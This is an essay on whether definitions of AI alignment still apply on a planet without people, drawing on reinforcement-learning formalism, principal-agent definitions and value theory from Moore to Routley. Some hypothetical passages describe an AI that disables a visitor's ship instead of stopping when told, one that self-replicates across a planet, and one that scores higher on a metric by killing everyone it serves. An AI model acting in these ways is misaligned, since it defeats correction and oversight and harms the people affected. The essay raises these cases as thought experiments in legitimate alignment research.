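# Whether AI alignment can be defined in a world without people

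## What the question asks

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, or in accordance with what people value. Nearly every definition of the term refers to people, whether as users whose instructions a system should follow or as humanity as a whole, whose good it should serve. The question is whether such definitions still make sense when the system acts in a world without people.

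Suppose a capable AI is on a planet where no human has ever lived. It controls several thousand machines that can dig, smelt and build, and has enough power to run them for centuries. It could melt the polar ice, grind down a mountain range for metal, cover the plains with copies of itself, or switch everything off. To decide whether any of these would be misaligned, we might first ask who sent the AI. If a mining company on Earth sent it to fetch ore, covering the plains with copies of itself would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, because the company did not want that. It is less clear what "misaligned" would mean if nobody sent the AI, or if its senders are gone.

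The easy version of the question has a real example on Mars. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made the first drives on another planet along routes planned by an AI, Anthropic's model Claude. Human route planners had no input, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the length of the path as about four hundred metres, through a field of rocks, and notes that a signal from Earth takes about twenty minutes to reach a rover there. Although nobody lives on Mars, we don't need a new theory to say what a bad route would have been. An earlier rover, Spirit, sank into soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually stopped trying to free it, according to the trade magazine R&D World. A route that led Perseverance into similar ground would have been a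 bad one because the standard is what the engineers on Earth want.

### Three ways for people to be missing

A world without people may be one where humans never existed, one where they died out, or one where they exist outside the environment, as the designers of a simulation do.

If humans never existed, there are no human wishes for the AI to follow or violate, so a definition of alignment based on human wishes refers to nothing unless it uses the wishes of humans in some other possible world. The AI's existence also needs another explanation. Other beings may have built it, or it may exist only as an agent in a theorist's model.

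If humans died out, their wishes would still have been real and might have left traces. Whether alignment could then be defined depends on whether a wish still counts once nobody holds it. Conitzer's *Ant Aligned Humans* approaches this case through an invented memoir, in which humans have become aligned with ants and spend their days on tasks that support them. The ants start to die in large numbers for no obvious reason, and the humans cannot tell whether this calls for a response. They keep supporting the remaining ants as the colonies collapse, still doing their tasks well and not especially troubled. The difficulty is that an AI serving humans in the same way need not change its work at all when the last person dies.

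If humans are outside the agent's world, they have wishes now and can often stop the whole process, but the agent may be unable to observe them or do anything for them. This kind of absence is routine. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that agents almost always learn from their own fresh experience inside a simulator, and that the researchers own the process that generates the data. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, trained on millions of games against itself. Its world contained a board, stones and another copy of the program as an opponent, but no people. The goal of winning was chosen by people outside that world.

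### Agents, environments and those who count

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has terms that can describe worlds without people exactly. The *agent* chooses the actions. The *environment* is everything outside the agent. In Rawat's account, this includes other agents, and "the human, if present at all, is part of the environment".

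At each step the agent takes an action from a set $\mathcal A$ and receives an observation from a set $\mathcal O$. The record so far is a history, and $\mathcal H$ is the set of all finite histories. Writing $\Delta$ for the probability distributions over a set, *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an environment as a map from a history and an action to the chances of each next observation:

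$$e:\mathcal H\times\mathcal A\to\Delta(\mathcal O)$$

The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting, which *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as a map from histories to the chances of each action:

$$\pi:\mathcal H\to\Delta(\mathcal A)$$

For the AI on the planet, an action might be an order to a digging machine and an observation might be a camera image. Neither formula mentions a human, so they can describe a world without humans as easily as any other. Mars was the easy case because, by this definition, the rover's environment includes the people on Earth who send it commands and receive its pictures. Here, a *people-free world* is an environment with no living humans in it, which an uninhabited planet may or may not be.

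The agent's goal is usually expressed as a *reward function*, $R:\mathcal A\times\mathcal O\to\mathbb R$, which gives a number to each action and the observation that follows. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these numbers, with later ones discounted. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* derives $R$ from a preference relation over histories that obeys certain axioms. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* instead makes the reward part of what the environment sends back. The two conventions are nearly interchangeable in ordinary use, but they can differ once people are removed from the world. If the reward is a score that a person types in, then without that person the scores stop or something else produces them. If the reward is a fixed function of the weight that a scale reports, removing the person doesn't change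 the function.

A *utility function*, $U:\mathcal W\to\mathbb R$, assigns a number to each world in a set $\mathcal W$, where a world includes the parts that the agent never observes. An agent rewarded for the reading on a scale that weighs ore does just as well by leaning on the scale as by bringing in ore. A utility function over worlds can assign different numbers to these two outcomes, even when the reading is the same.

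So far the agent has nothing to be misaligned with, since $R$ and $U$ only describe what it pursues. The missing party is the *principal*, the person or group on whose behalf the agent acts and whose instructions it should follow. $U_P$ denotes the principal's own utility function. The term "principal" comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have other incentives or know things the principal does not. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies it to AI. It defines the alignment problem as one that arises when a principal, explicitly specified as human, delegates tasks to an AI agent. The problem can arise because the agent's objective differs from the principal's true objective or because the two have different information.

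A *stakeholder* is any being whose interests or wishes count in judging what the agent does; write $S$ for the set of them. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, Askell and Carlsmith reserve "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They distinguish principals from others whose interests matter, such as third parties in a conversation. LaCroix similarly separates the users and companies an AI serves from the people it affects, but allows either group to be cast as the principal. Keeping the two roles strictly separate is useful in a world without people. For example, a planet with grazing herds has stakeholders, if animals count, but no principal, because a herd gives no instructions.

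The last term, *axiology*, comes from ethics and means a theory that ranks worlds as better or worse. We write $w\succeq w'$ when world $w$ is at least as good as world $w'$. An axiology differs from $U_P$ because a principal can want the worse of two worlds. It can also be stated without mentioning a principal, though philosophers dispute whether any axiology is true of a world without people.

Let $L(w)$ be the set of beings in a world $w$ whose lives can go well or badly. A people-free world has no living humans in $L(w)$, but it may have whales or digital minds. An *empty world* has $L(w)=\varnothing$. The planet in the example is people-free by stipulation. Whether it is empty depends on what lives there and on whether the AI itself can fare well or badly, since a world containing such an AI is not empty. Askell and Carlsmith express uncertainty about whether Claude might have some kind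 of consciousness or moral status.

Extinction adds a complication because an axiology usually ranks whole worlds, including their pasts. A planet whose people died out a thousand years ago has no humans now, but its history differs from that of a world where nobody ever lived.

### What counts as an answer

"Is the AI on the planet misaligned?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

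One part of the question is whether a definition of alignment, applied to an agent and its circumstances in a world without people, gives any verdict at all. "An AI is aligned if it does what its principal wants" gives no verdict on an AI without a principal. "An AI is aligned if it never acts against a human's wishes" does give one, but it counts every policy as aligned, from melting the ice to doing nothing. The removal test sorts definitions on this point by deleting the human from each one and checking what verdict, if any, it then gives.

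Another question is whether the agent could know the answer. Suppose the planet once had inhabitants, the definition requires the AI to do what they would have wanted, and lava has buried every record they left. An answer exists, because those people did have wishes. But take two environments $e$ and $e'$ that differ only in what the inhabitants had wanted. If $e(h,a)=e'(h,a)$ for every history $h$ and action $a$, then the AI sees the same things in both, and any policy behaves the same way in both. The same policy may be aligned in $e$ and misaligned in $e'$ under the definition, and the AI cannot find out which environment it is in. LaCroix's second source of misalignment, unequal information, usually brings to mind a principal who cannot see what the agent is doing, but here the agent lacks the information and nobody is left to provide it.

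The question also asks whether a definition gives the right answer. Any agent could work out the verdict "every policy passes", but if melting the ice would drown the grazing herds, many people would still call that verdict wrong. *An Anthropic Principle for Formulations of AI Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls for a rule that picks out people as the ones to serve in present circumstances and that there is also good reason to trust in other circumstances. In its example, we meet aliens who are like us but blue, and a definition written only for humans would ignore their interests. A definition alone can't show that its verdicts are right, so somebody has to compare them with an axiology, or at least with some firm judgements about cases.

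### A relation or a property

A planet without people matters even if nobody ever encounters one, because it tests what sort of thing alignment is. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) opens with the claim that alignment is a binary relation, so anyone who uses the word must say what is being aligned and with what. The paper finds that researchers answer the second question with developers' intentions, an external normative standard, or targets that do not involve an AI takeover. Intentions require someone to have them, but it is much less clear that a normative standard requires anyone to hold it.

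The other possibility is that an agent could be aligned by itself, the way a thing has mass. Philosophers call such properties intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) contrasts mass with weight, which a thing has because of how it interacts with the world around it. Lewis and Langton (2010), in *Defining 'intrinsic'*, trace one proposed test to Jaegwon Kim. Under this test, a property is intrinsic if a "lonely" object could have it. A lonely object is one that coexists with no other contingent thing, meaning no other thing that might have failed to exist. Being six metres from a rhododendron correctly fails this test. Lewis objected that loneliness passes, since a lonely object has it, even though loneliness is not intrinsic.

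That objection applies to alignment. "Wrongs no human" is true of a lonely AI only because there is nobody to wrong. Langton and Lewis considered a stricter requirement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in four parts: a lonely thing must be able to have the property and able to lack it, and so must a thing with company. "Wrongs no human" fails this requirement because no lonely AI could lack it. But some properties meet all four conditions without being intrinsic, and the encyclopedia gives the example of being either a lonely cube or a non-cube with company. An alignment theorist could accidentally write a definition with the same flaw. An agent can meet or fail "Does what humans want if there are any, and otherwise digs for ore" with or without people around, but the second half of the definition has nothing to do with the first.

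A world without people can also still contain things other than the agent. A rock would have weight even if there were no humans, but its weight depends on the planet it is on. Similarly, a definition of alignment that doesn't require people might still relate the agent to something else, such as animals or a moral standard, rather than make alignment a property of the agent alone.

The question has practical stakes too. R&D World reports that before JPL sent the AI's routes to Mars, it ran each one through a digital twin, a simulated copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Engineers outside the simulation knew what they wanted from the rover inside it. Researchers who test a more general agent in a world without people and then release it among people need "aligned" to mean the same thing in both places. The question also arises for an AI sent far from Earth.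 The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, so an AI there would wait over eight years for a reply to any question it sent home. In the meantime, it could not tell whether the people who sent it were still alive.

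## Where the human appears in definitions of alignment

The human has different roles in different definitions of alignment. In some, the human wants something or delegates a task. In others, the human is one of the people who agreed on a rule, or an organism that has to survive. How a definition applies to a world without people depends largely on which role the human has in it.

### Five definitions

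Under the broadest definition, which Jha and colleagues call Task Reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, and any shortfall from the most competent output possible is misalignment. Humans appear in this definition as the source of the task. A vision model that describes images wrongly is misaligned in this sense, and so is a chatbot that ignores instructions.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, uses a narrower notion called intent alignment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described it as the AI "trying to do what you want it to do", so an AI can be aligned in this sense and still fail to do what you want. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that the AI must do more than happen to want what its principal wants. It must act on something like a hypothesis about the principal's wishes, for example that they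 would prefer apples to oranges. The AI's own aim therefore refers to the human, as it also does in assistance games, which are formal models of an AI inferring what a person wants.

In LaCroix's structural definition, the human is the principal, the party who delegates. Misalignment can arise from a mismatch of objectives or information, or because several principals want different things. A system can therefore be well aligned with the company that sells it but badly aligned with the people it affects. LaCroix concludes that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what we give up to align it.

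In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI should meet the standards of its social role, which human stakeholders negotiate. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, who leaves hard choices to the person being helped and may refuse to harm others. They object to using anyone's preferences as the target, since preferences change, conflict and are sometimes unacceptable. They point out that the people who rate chatbot answers for training already judge whether an answer is truthful or harmless, not whether they personally would want it.

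The least demanding definition requires only that the AI not change the world so much that humans could no longer survive in it. This definition treats humans as bodies that tolerate only a certain range of temperatures, gases and poisons, so it doesn't depend on anyone's wishes.

### Removing the human

We can treat a definition of alignment as a function $D$ that takes a policy $\pi$ and an environment $e$ and returns a verdict or a score. The removal test keeps the definition's wording but replaces $e$ with $e^-$, the same environment without its humans. We then evaluate $D(\pi,e^-)$ for every policy. The strictest version also removes whoever built or sent the AI.

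Intent alignment is a relation between an AI and a principal, so it is undefined if there is no principal. An AI can still try to do what its principals want after they have all died. It can also do so if it wrongly believes it had principals, much as a child can write a letter to Father Christmas. We could tell such an AI apart from one that had stopped trying, but we couldn't say that either was aligned with anybody.

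LaCroix's definition gives a similar result. If nobody delegated a task to the AI, no alignment problem arises, but it doesn't follow that the AI is aligned, because there is nobody for whom it could be aligned enough. Dropping "human" from "human principal" would extend the definition to an AI built by aliens, but not to an AI without a principal.

A definition can instead be *trivially satisfied*, which tends to happen when it only describes failure. Under what Jha and colleagues call Social Judiciousness, an AI is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or exacerbate undesirable trends in society. Without a society there are no such trends, so if this is the only way to be misaligned, every policy counts as aligned, including one that grinds down a mountain range.

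Under the third concept, Takeover Avoidance, an AI is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Whether this definition needs humans depends on what "undesirable" means. If it means "unwanted by humans", every policy again counts as aligned in a world without people, but if it means "bad by a standard that nobody needs to hold", removing the humans doesn't change which policies count as aligned.

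The survival definition is ambiguous in the same way. If it refers to the particular humans alive in that world, every policy passes because there are no such humans. If it refers to the conditions a human body could tolerate, an AI that removes a planet's breathable air fails even if nobody ever breathed it. But an AI that melts the ice and drowns the grazing herds still passes if a human could live on the remaining land.

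Definitions that give scores can return *the same constant for every policy*. One view that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out in order to criticise it is that an AI should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. If person $i$ assigns utility $U_i(x)$ to an outcome $x$ and has weight $w_i$, the AI's utility is

$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

With $n=0$ the sum has no terms, so it equals 0 for every outcome. Covering the plains with machines and switching everything off both score 0. Dividing by $n$ to get an average gives $0/0$, which is undefined. The score also stays constant only if no policy creates people, and an AI with a store of frozen embryos might create some. A score of 0 differs from a trivial pass because it counts as a pass or a fail only once somebody chooses a pass mark.

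Finally, the verdict can be *unchanged*, because the standard does not depend on people being present. A driverless car can still run a red light on a deserted road. A survey robot's report of forty tonnes of ore is false if the scale showed thirty, whether or not anyone reads it. A requirement to do what is morally right would also belong here, if there are moral truths that don't depend on people.

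Role standards depend on people more than these examples suggest, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate them. If people died out, the rule would remain, and it would still be true that they had agreed to it. If people had never existed, we could still describe the rule and check whether the car broke it, but nobody would have agreed to it, so it is unclear why breaking it would be misalignment. The ideal of a good assistant is even harder to apply without people, because there would be nobody to assist.

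Task Reliability has two parts. The first, doing what we want, is undefined without a "we". The second, the comparison with the most competent possible output, still works wherever we can state the task without reference to what anyone wants, as in Go, where a program wins or loses whether or not anyone is watching. But this comparison only measures skill. An AI that covers the plains with copies of itself may be as competent at that as anything could be. If nobody exists to want anything, nothing makes digging for ore the right task rather than self-copying.

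### What the AI does and what it would do

These results concern an AI's behaviour in one environment. Alignment can also mean a disposition, which includes what the AI would do in circumstances that may never occur.

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that comes from a problem with the system's objectives, rather than from a mistake in pursuing them. A system is "practically aligned" if it never behaves this way on the inputs it will actually receive. It is "fully aligned" if it would not do so on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe, including events as unlikely as a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a lightning bolt all hitting a bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond.

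*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly represents alignment by a hypothesis about how an agent behaves across all possible interaction histories. A policy maps each of these histories to an action, including histories in which a person appears, even if the AI is somewhere that such histories never happen.

Suppose two AIs on identical uninhabited planets behave identically for a thousand years. If a ship's crew landed and told each AI to stop, the first would stop and the second would disable the ship. On the dispositional reading, the first may be aligned and the second is not, even while both are alone. A lone AI can therefore have or lack alignment in this sense, whereas every lone AI satisfies "wrongs no human". We could not tell the two AIs apart even from a perfect record of the thousand years.

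Carlsmith's definition still refers to humans indirectly, because "unintended" refers to the designers, but a designer doesn't have to be human or to survive. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Bob wants as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, who wants the same. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as Fred keeps trying to maximise paperclips on every physically possible input, even where this kills Bob. Worlds without Bob can also be ranked by how many paperclips they contain, so Bob's goal can still serve as a standard for Fred when Bob is gone.

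Human intentions usually have more gaps than Bob's. Carlsmith concedes that there may be no answer to whether designers intended a robot to react in a certain way to an asteroid impact, because they never considered asteroids. He suggests that "would be unwanted" may be a better test in such cases. Similarly, if designers only pictured their AI among people, there may be no answer to what they intended it to do in a world without people.

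The dispositional reading lets us call a lone AI aligned because of how it would treat people, but it sets no standard for what the AI does while alone. Suppose two more AIs would both obey a visitor at once, but until a visitor comes, one leaves its planet alone and the other melts the ice and drowns the herds. If alignment is a disposition to treat people properly, the two are equally aligned.

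Making the disposition more stable does not help. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that approved outputs are not enough for alignment and that we need evidence of dispositions that hold up under disturbance and changing incentives. But he also notes that a system could have all the structure needed for a stable character and still organise itself around indefensible ends. The second AI, for example, might have a very stable disposition to melt ice.

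A defender could reply that a well-designed AI would have a default for situations like this. Carlsmith describes systems that shut down in a controlled way, or ask people for guidance, when they receive an input their designers didn't intend them to handle. On a planet with nobody to ask, an AI with this default would shut down instead of melting the ice. The reply works for an AI whose designers chose such a default, but the standard then comes from the designers' caution, not from how the AI would treat a visitor. An AI that nobody designed still has no standard for what it does alone.

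### Adding up many worlds

If alignment covers many environments, we need some way to combine them. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) faced the same problem in measuring intelligence, which they describe as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ is a set of computable environments, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward, at most 1, of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

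We can borrow the idea of weighting environments and replace reward with a score for alignment. Suppose a town has weight 1/2, and a crewed ship and a planet without people each have weight 1/4. Let $c$ be the score that every policy gets on the planet.

| Policy | Town (1/2) | Ship (1/4) | Planet without people (1/4) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.80 | $c$ | $0.65+c/4$ |
| Y | 0.85 | 0.95 | $c$ | $0.6625+c/4$ |

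Y is ahead by 0.0125 whatever $c$ is. If the planet's score is undefined, we can drop the planet and rescale the other weights to 2/3 and 1/3. Y still wins, with a total of about 0.883 to X's 0.867. X can win only if the planet's score depends on the policy and is more than 0.05 higher for X than for Y. For example, if the planet's score is 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y, the totals are 0.80 and 0.7875.

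The constant does matter if we want to pass or fail policies as well as rank them. With a pass mark of 0.8, both policies pass when $c=1$ and both fail when $c=0$, although neither policy's behavior has changed.

Legg and Hutter's framework always has something to score, even in a world without people, because every environment sends the agent a reward. But they describe a complex environment where the reward is maximal whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including doing nothing. Similarly, if a definition of alignment returns a constant when there are no people, every policy is equally aligned.

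Weighting environments by simplicity would be an odd choice for alignment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The weights also depend on which reference computer is used to measure complexity. A bare planet is presumably easier to describe than a town, so a large share of the score could come from worlds without people, where a definition of alignment may not distinguish between policies at all. Weights based on where people expect to use the AI would avoid this, though somebody would have to choose them.

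The constant score given when there are no people has no effect on the ranking only if the AI can't affect whether there are people. Suppose we score an AI in the town each day by the share of residents' wishes it respects, and count a day without residents as a perfect 1, since no wish goes unrespected. Over 100 days, an AI that respects 90 per cent of wishes scores 90. An AI that kills everyone on the first day scores 0 for that day and 1 for each of the other 99, for a higher total of 99. If days without residents score 0 instead, the first AI still scores 90 and the second scores 0.

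## Whether anything is good or bad in a world without people

Whether a day without residents should score 1 or 0 depends on how good or bad a world without people is. A definition of alignment can't settle that, so we need an axiology, a theory of what is good or bad. Some philosophers think one lifeless world can be better than another, while others think nothing in a world matters unless some being there has experiences.

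### Reasons for everyone

Suppose Ann sees two children drowning and one of them is her daughter. Anyone nearby has a reason to help because the children will otherwise die, but Ann has an extra reason because one of them is her daughter. Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), calls a reason agent-neutral if we can state it in general form without referring back to the person who has it, and agent-relative if we can't. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) introduced the terms, also applied them to whole moral theories. An agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims, while an agent-relative theory may require each parent to put their own children first.

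*Agent-neutral value* gives every agent the same reason. We can write a neutral ranking of worlds as $w\succeq w'$, but an agent-relative ranking needs a subscript for the agent, $w\succeq_a w'$. The British philosopher G. E. Moore thought relative goodness made no sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he argued that if goodness is a simple property, a thing can't have it from one point of view and lack it from another, just as an object can't be square from only one point of view.

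Agent-neutral value doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, but it may still depend on someone existing. A utilitarian thinks that pain anywhere gives everyone a reason to prevent it. This makes the badness of pain agent-neutral, but there is no pain unless someone feels it. Neutrality means only that the ranking needs no subscript naming an agent. It leaves open whether value needs experience, that is, whether $w\succ w'$ can ever hold when both worlds are empty ($L(w)=L(w')=\varnothing$).

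### Two worlds that nobody sees

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that value needs experience. In *Methods of Ethics*, he considers the lasting things that people call good, apart from qualities of people themselves, and finds none that seems good out of relation to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". Beauty is the hardest case for him, but he thinks people who call it objective only mean that there is a standard of beauty valid for all minds. He says nobody would think it rational to make nature beautiful if no one could ever contemplate it.

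Sidgwick can also explain why beauty might seem to matter by itself. An artist may work for years without thinking about who will see the result, and a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it. They treat beauty or knowledge as an end, but Sidgwick thinks that, on reflection, these ends are worth pursuing only if they contribute to the happiness or excellence of conscious lives.

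Since Sidgwick's claim covers every case, a single counterexample would refute it. Moore offers one in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asks us to imagine the most beautiful world we can, with mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a heap of filth with no redeeming feature. He also asks us to suppose that no human has ever lived in or seen either world, or ever could. Moore thinks it is still better for the beautiful world to exist. If we agree, we have to accept that something other than human life can be worth aiming at. He concludes that if we could achieve nothing better, we would have a positive duty to make the world more beautiful. An AI alone on a planet might be unable to achieve anything better.

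Moore excludes only human beings from his two worlds. If songbirds flourish in one and rats get sick in the other, Sidgwick could agree that the first is better, because he counts the pleasure and pain of animals. To test whether value needs experience, we have to remove every being that can have experiences from both worlds.

A sceptic might object that we become observers of the two worlds when we imagine them. We picture the mountains from somewhere and enjoy the view, then picture the filth and recoil. Moore encourages this by telling us to fill one world with what we most admire and the other with what disgusts us. His defenders can reply that we can imagine a thing, such as a rock on an unexplored seabed, without imagining someone looking at it.

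This reply shows that the thought experiment is coherent, but our verdict might still come from how we feel when we imagine the two worlds. Someone who thought them equally good might choose the beautiful one anyway, since doing so requires no sacrifice. A better test is whether we would accept a day's toothache to bring about the beautiful world, if we would then forget the choice and so never enjoy the thought of it. Anyone who would accept the toothache probably thinks the beautiful world is better.

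Moore might not have valued the beautiful world much. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, he writes that the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible" next to that of consciousness of beauty. By 1912 he had gone further, writing in *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of his *Ethics*, that it seems to him nothing can be intrinsically good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. He adds that nothing can be intrinsically bad unless it contains some feeling. On this view neither of his two worlds is good or bad, so the beautiful one is no better.

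Moore had changed his mind about which things are good, but not about what it means to call them good. In the 1912 chapter, he still denied that calling something intrinsically good means that any being, human or not, has some attitude towards it. So we can think both that truths about value don't depend on anyone's opinion and that nothing in an empty world has value.

Even if unseen beauty is worth nothing, destroying it can matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore thought that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. Suppose admiring an imagined mountain is worth 2 and an unseen mountain is worth 0, but admiring a real mountain adds a further 5, for a total of 7. An AI that flattens the mountain destroys no value if nobody would ever have come, but it destroys 5 if a visitor would have admired the view and now has to imagine it.

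### The last man

In 1973 the New Zealand philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the surname Sylvan, proposed a case that closely resembles Moore's. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, quotes the original version, in which the last man to survive the collapse of the world system eliminates every living thing he can, animal or plant, though he may do it painlessly.

Routley argued against a principle he saw at the core of Western ethics, that people should be able to do what they wish as long as they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. As Lamb sets out the argument, if the principle is correct, the last man does nothing impermissible. But what he does is impermissible, so the principle is false.

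This argument concerns whether an act is wrong, not whether the world is worse afterwards. Lamb points out that Routley's 1973 paper doesn't mention intrinsic value. Routley didn't add that the last man destroys things of value until 1980, in a paper with Val Routley. Until then, a critic could accept that the last man acts wrongly but blame his motives, since he seems to be killing everything for the sake of it.

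Routley's second case removes the bad motive. In it, there are many last people, and they know that radiation has made reproduction impossible. They humanely kill every wild animal, empty the seas of fish and replace the forests with quarries and plantations. They may do this to meet reasonable needs, or to keep everyone busy so that they worry less about extinction. Routley thought that they still behave badly. Lamb observes that in this case, unlike in the original, we must weigh a temporary benefit to people against a permanent loss.

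We might still accuse the last people of a vice, such as indifference to nature. To be sure we are judging the outcome, we need a case where nobody is at fault. Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, suggested one in 1974, in which all humans and any other persons are certain to be destroyed next Christmas Day. Benn thought that anyone who cares about art would regret the destruction more if some outstanding works were destroyed at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. If he is right, much of the force of the last man case may come from the man's character or from the living things he kills.

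The animals complicate the case. The Ethics Centre's *thought experiment the last man on earth* describes their killing as painless and efficient, so we can't object that they suffer, but a deer killed at two still loses the good years it would have had. Someone who thinks that only the quality of lives matters can therefore condemn the last man. The Routleys recognised a similar problem with another of their examples, about wilderness. They said it would need a version without sentient beings to count against people who already extend ethics to animals.

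In a blog post also called *The Last Man* (2010), the last human considers destroying the last redwood for fun, and only plants, microbes and invertebrates will remain after this person dies. This version removes the deer but brings back the bad motive. Suppose instead the person burns the tree to keep warm on their last night. Many people would probably see nothing wrong with this, but a defender of the redwood could say that the warmth matters more than the tree. So suppose lightning destroys the redwood an hour after the person dies. If we still think the world is worse for it, and trees have no interests of their own, then we value something besides how lives go.

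Don Mannison, another early critic, asked what we could say to people who don't share such intuitions. A survey would only show how many people share them. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), argue that people who value only human interests face the same difficulty. If human interests matter only as a means to something else, we can ask why that thing matters, and the regress stops only when we treat something as valuable in itself. This is a good reply to anyone who finds intrinsic value mysterious in forests but not in people, though it doesn't give us a reason to think that forests have it.

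### Three theories of value

These cases divide three kinds of theory. *Welfarism* is the view that the value of a world depends only on how well the lives in it go. If $u_i(w)$ measures how well being $i$'s life goes in world $w$, the value of the world is

$$V(w)=F\big((u_i(w))_{i\in L(w)}\big)$$

where $F$ is some rule for combining lives. Every empty world gives $F$ the same input, an empty list, so any two empty worlds have equal value. Welfarists must therefore reject Moore's original verdict when neither world contains a being with welfare. How an empty world compares with a populated one depends on the choice of $F$, which is a matter for population ethics. If the herds on our planet have welfare, however, the planet isn't empty, and an AI that drowns them can make things worse even if nobody ever hears about it.

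Other philosophers believe in *impersonal goods*, such as beauty or the survival of species, whose value doesn't consist in a benefit to anyone. In the simplest version, we add a term for these goods:

$$V(w)=F\big((u_i(w))_{i\in L(w)}\big)+I(w)$$

Now empty worlds can differ in value, because $I(w)$ can differ. But somebody has to decide which things belong in $I$ and how much they count. Lamb suspects that even the most ardent environmentalists would find it odd to give intrinsic value to the molten rock inside the Earth. An AI that had to choose between saving a spectacular canyon and a dull species of moss would need more than the claim that nature has value.

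*Fitting-attitude theories* define the good as what it is fitting to favour, that is, to desire, admire or protect. A waterfall could then be good even if nobody favours it, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody drops it. But the definition doesn't settle whether it is fitting to favour an unseen waterfall, so Moore's critics and defenders could both accept it and still disagree about his two worlds. Sidgwick defined the good as what one ought to desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but he saw no point in producing beauty that nobody could contemplate.

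The definition also has a problem in worlds without people. Krister Bykvist, in *No Good Fit* (2009), considers a world with happy egrets but no past, present or future agents. Such a world seems good, but nobody in it could favour it, because anyone who did would be an agent. A defender can reply that we favour it from our own world, by judging that it would be good if such a world existed. That seems right to me in the case of the egrets, but it means that the attitudes don't belong to anyone in the world we are judging.

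A fitting-attitude theory differs from the view that things are good only because someone actually values them. Robert Elliot, an early commentator on Routley, worked out what the second view implies once people are gone. Lamb reports that Elliot requires only that someone values a thing at some time, even if they aren't alive when it exists. If Routley in 1978 wanted stands of mountain ash to survive in 2078, that could give them value in 2078 even if everyone had died. Things on a planet whose people are extinct could therefore still have value, if those people cared about what would happen there. But in a universe where nobody ever values anything, the mountains on a planet don't meet Elliot's condition and so have no value.

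Even if value does come from valuers, it doesn't follow that only their interests count. Routley and Routley take apart an argument that it does:

1. Values depend on the preferences of valuers.
2. Valuers' preferences depend on their own interests.
3. Valuers are humans.
4. So values depend on human interests.

They reject the second step, which resembles the egoist's claim that people always act for their own benefit. Some people work to protect a wilderness they never expect to see. We could insist that they have an "interest" in it, but then "interest" covers anything a person values, and the conclusion is only that values depend on what valuers value.

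### Aligning an AI with what is right

If there are moral truths about worlds without people, we could define an aligned AI as one that acts on them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discusses giving an AI the goal of doing what is morally right and relying on its superior intelligence to work out what that is. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024), Dale and Saad call such a goal an indirect normative target, because it picks out the right values without listing them. They contrast it with psychological targets, such as human preferences, and procedural targets, such as the result of a referendum.

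If *moral realism* holds, meaning here that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, then alignment can be defined as doing "what is morally right" without reference to humans, unlike definitions based on human preferences or a referendum. But this definition may still fail to distinguish between policies. If the true moral theory tells agents only to promote welfare, then on an empty planet every policy that keeps it empty and affects nobody elsewhere is equally right. If the planet has herds of animals, or if the AI could build machines that suffer, some policies can be wrong under the same theory while others are not.

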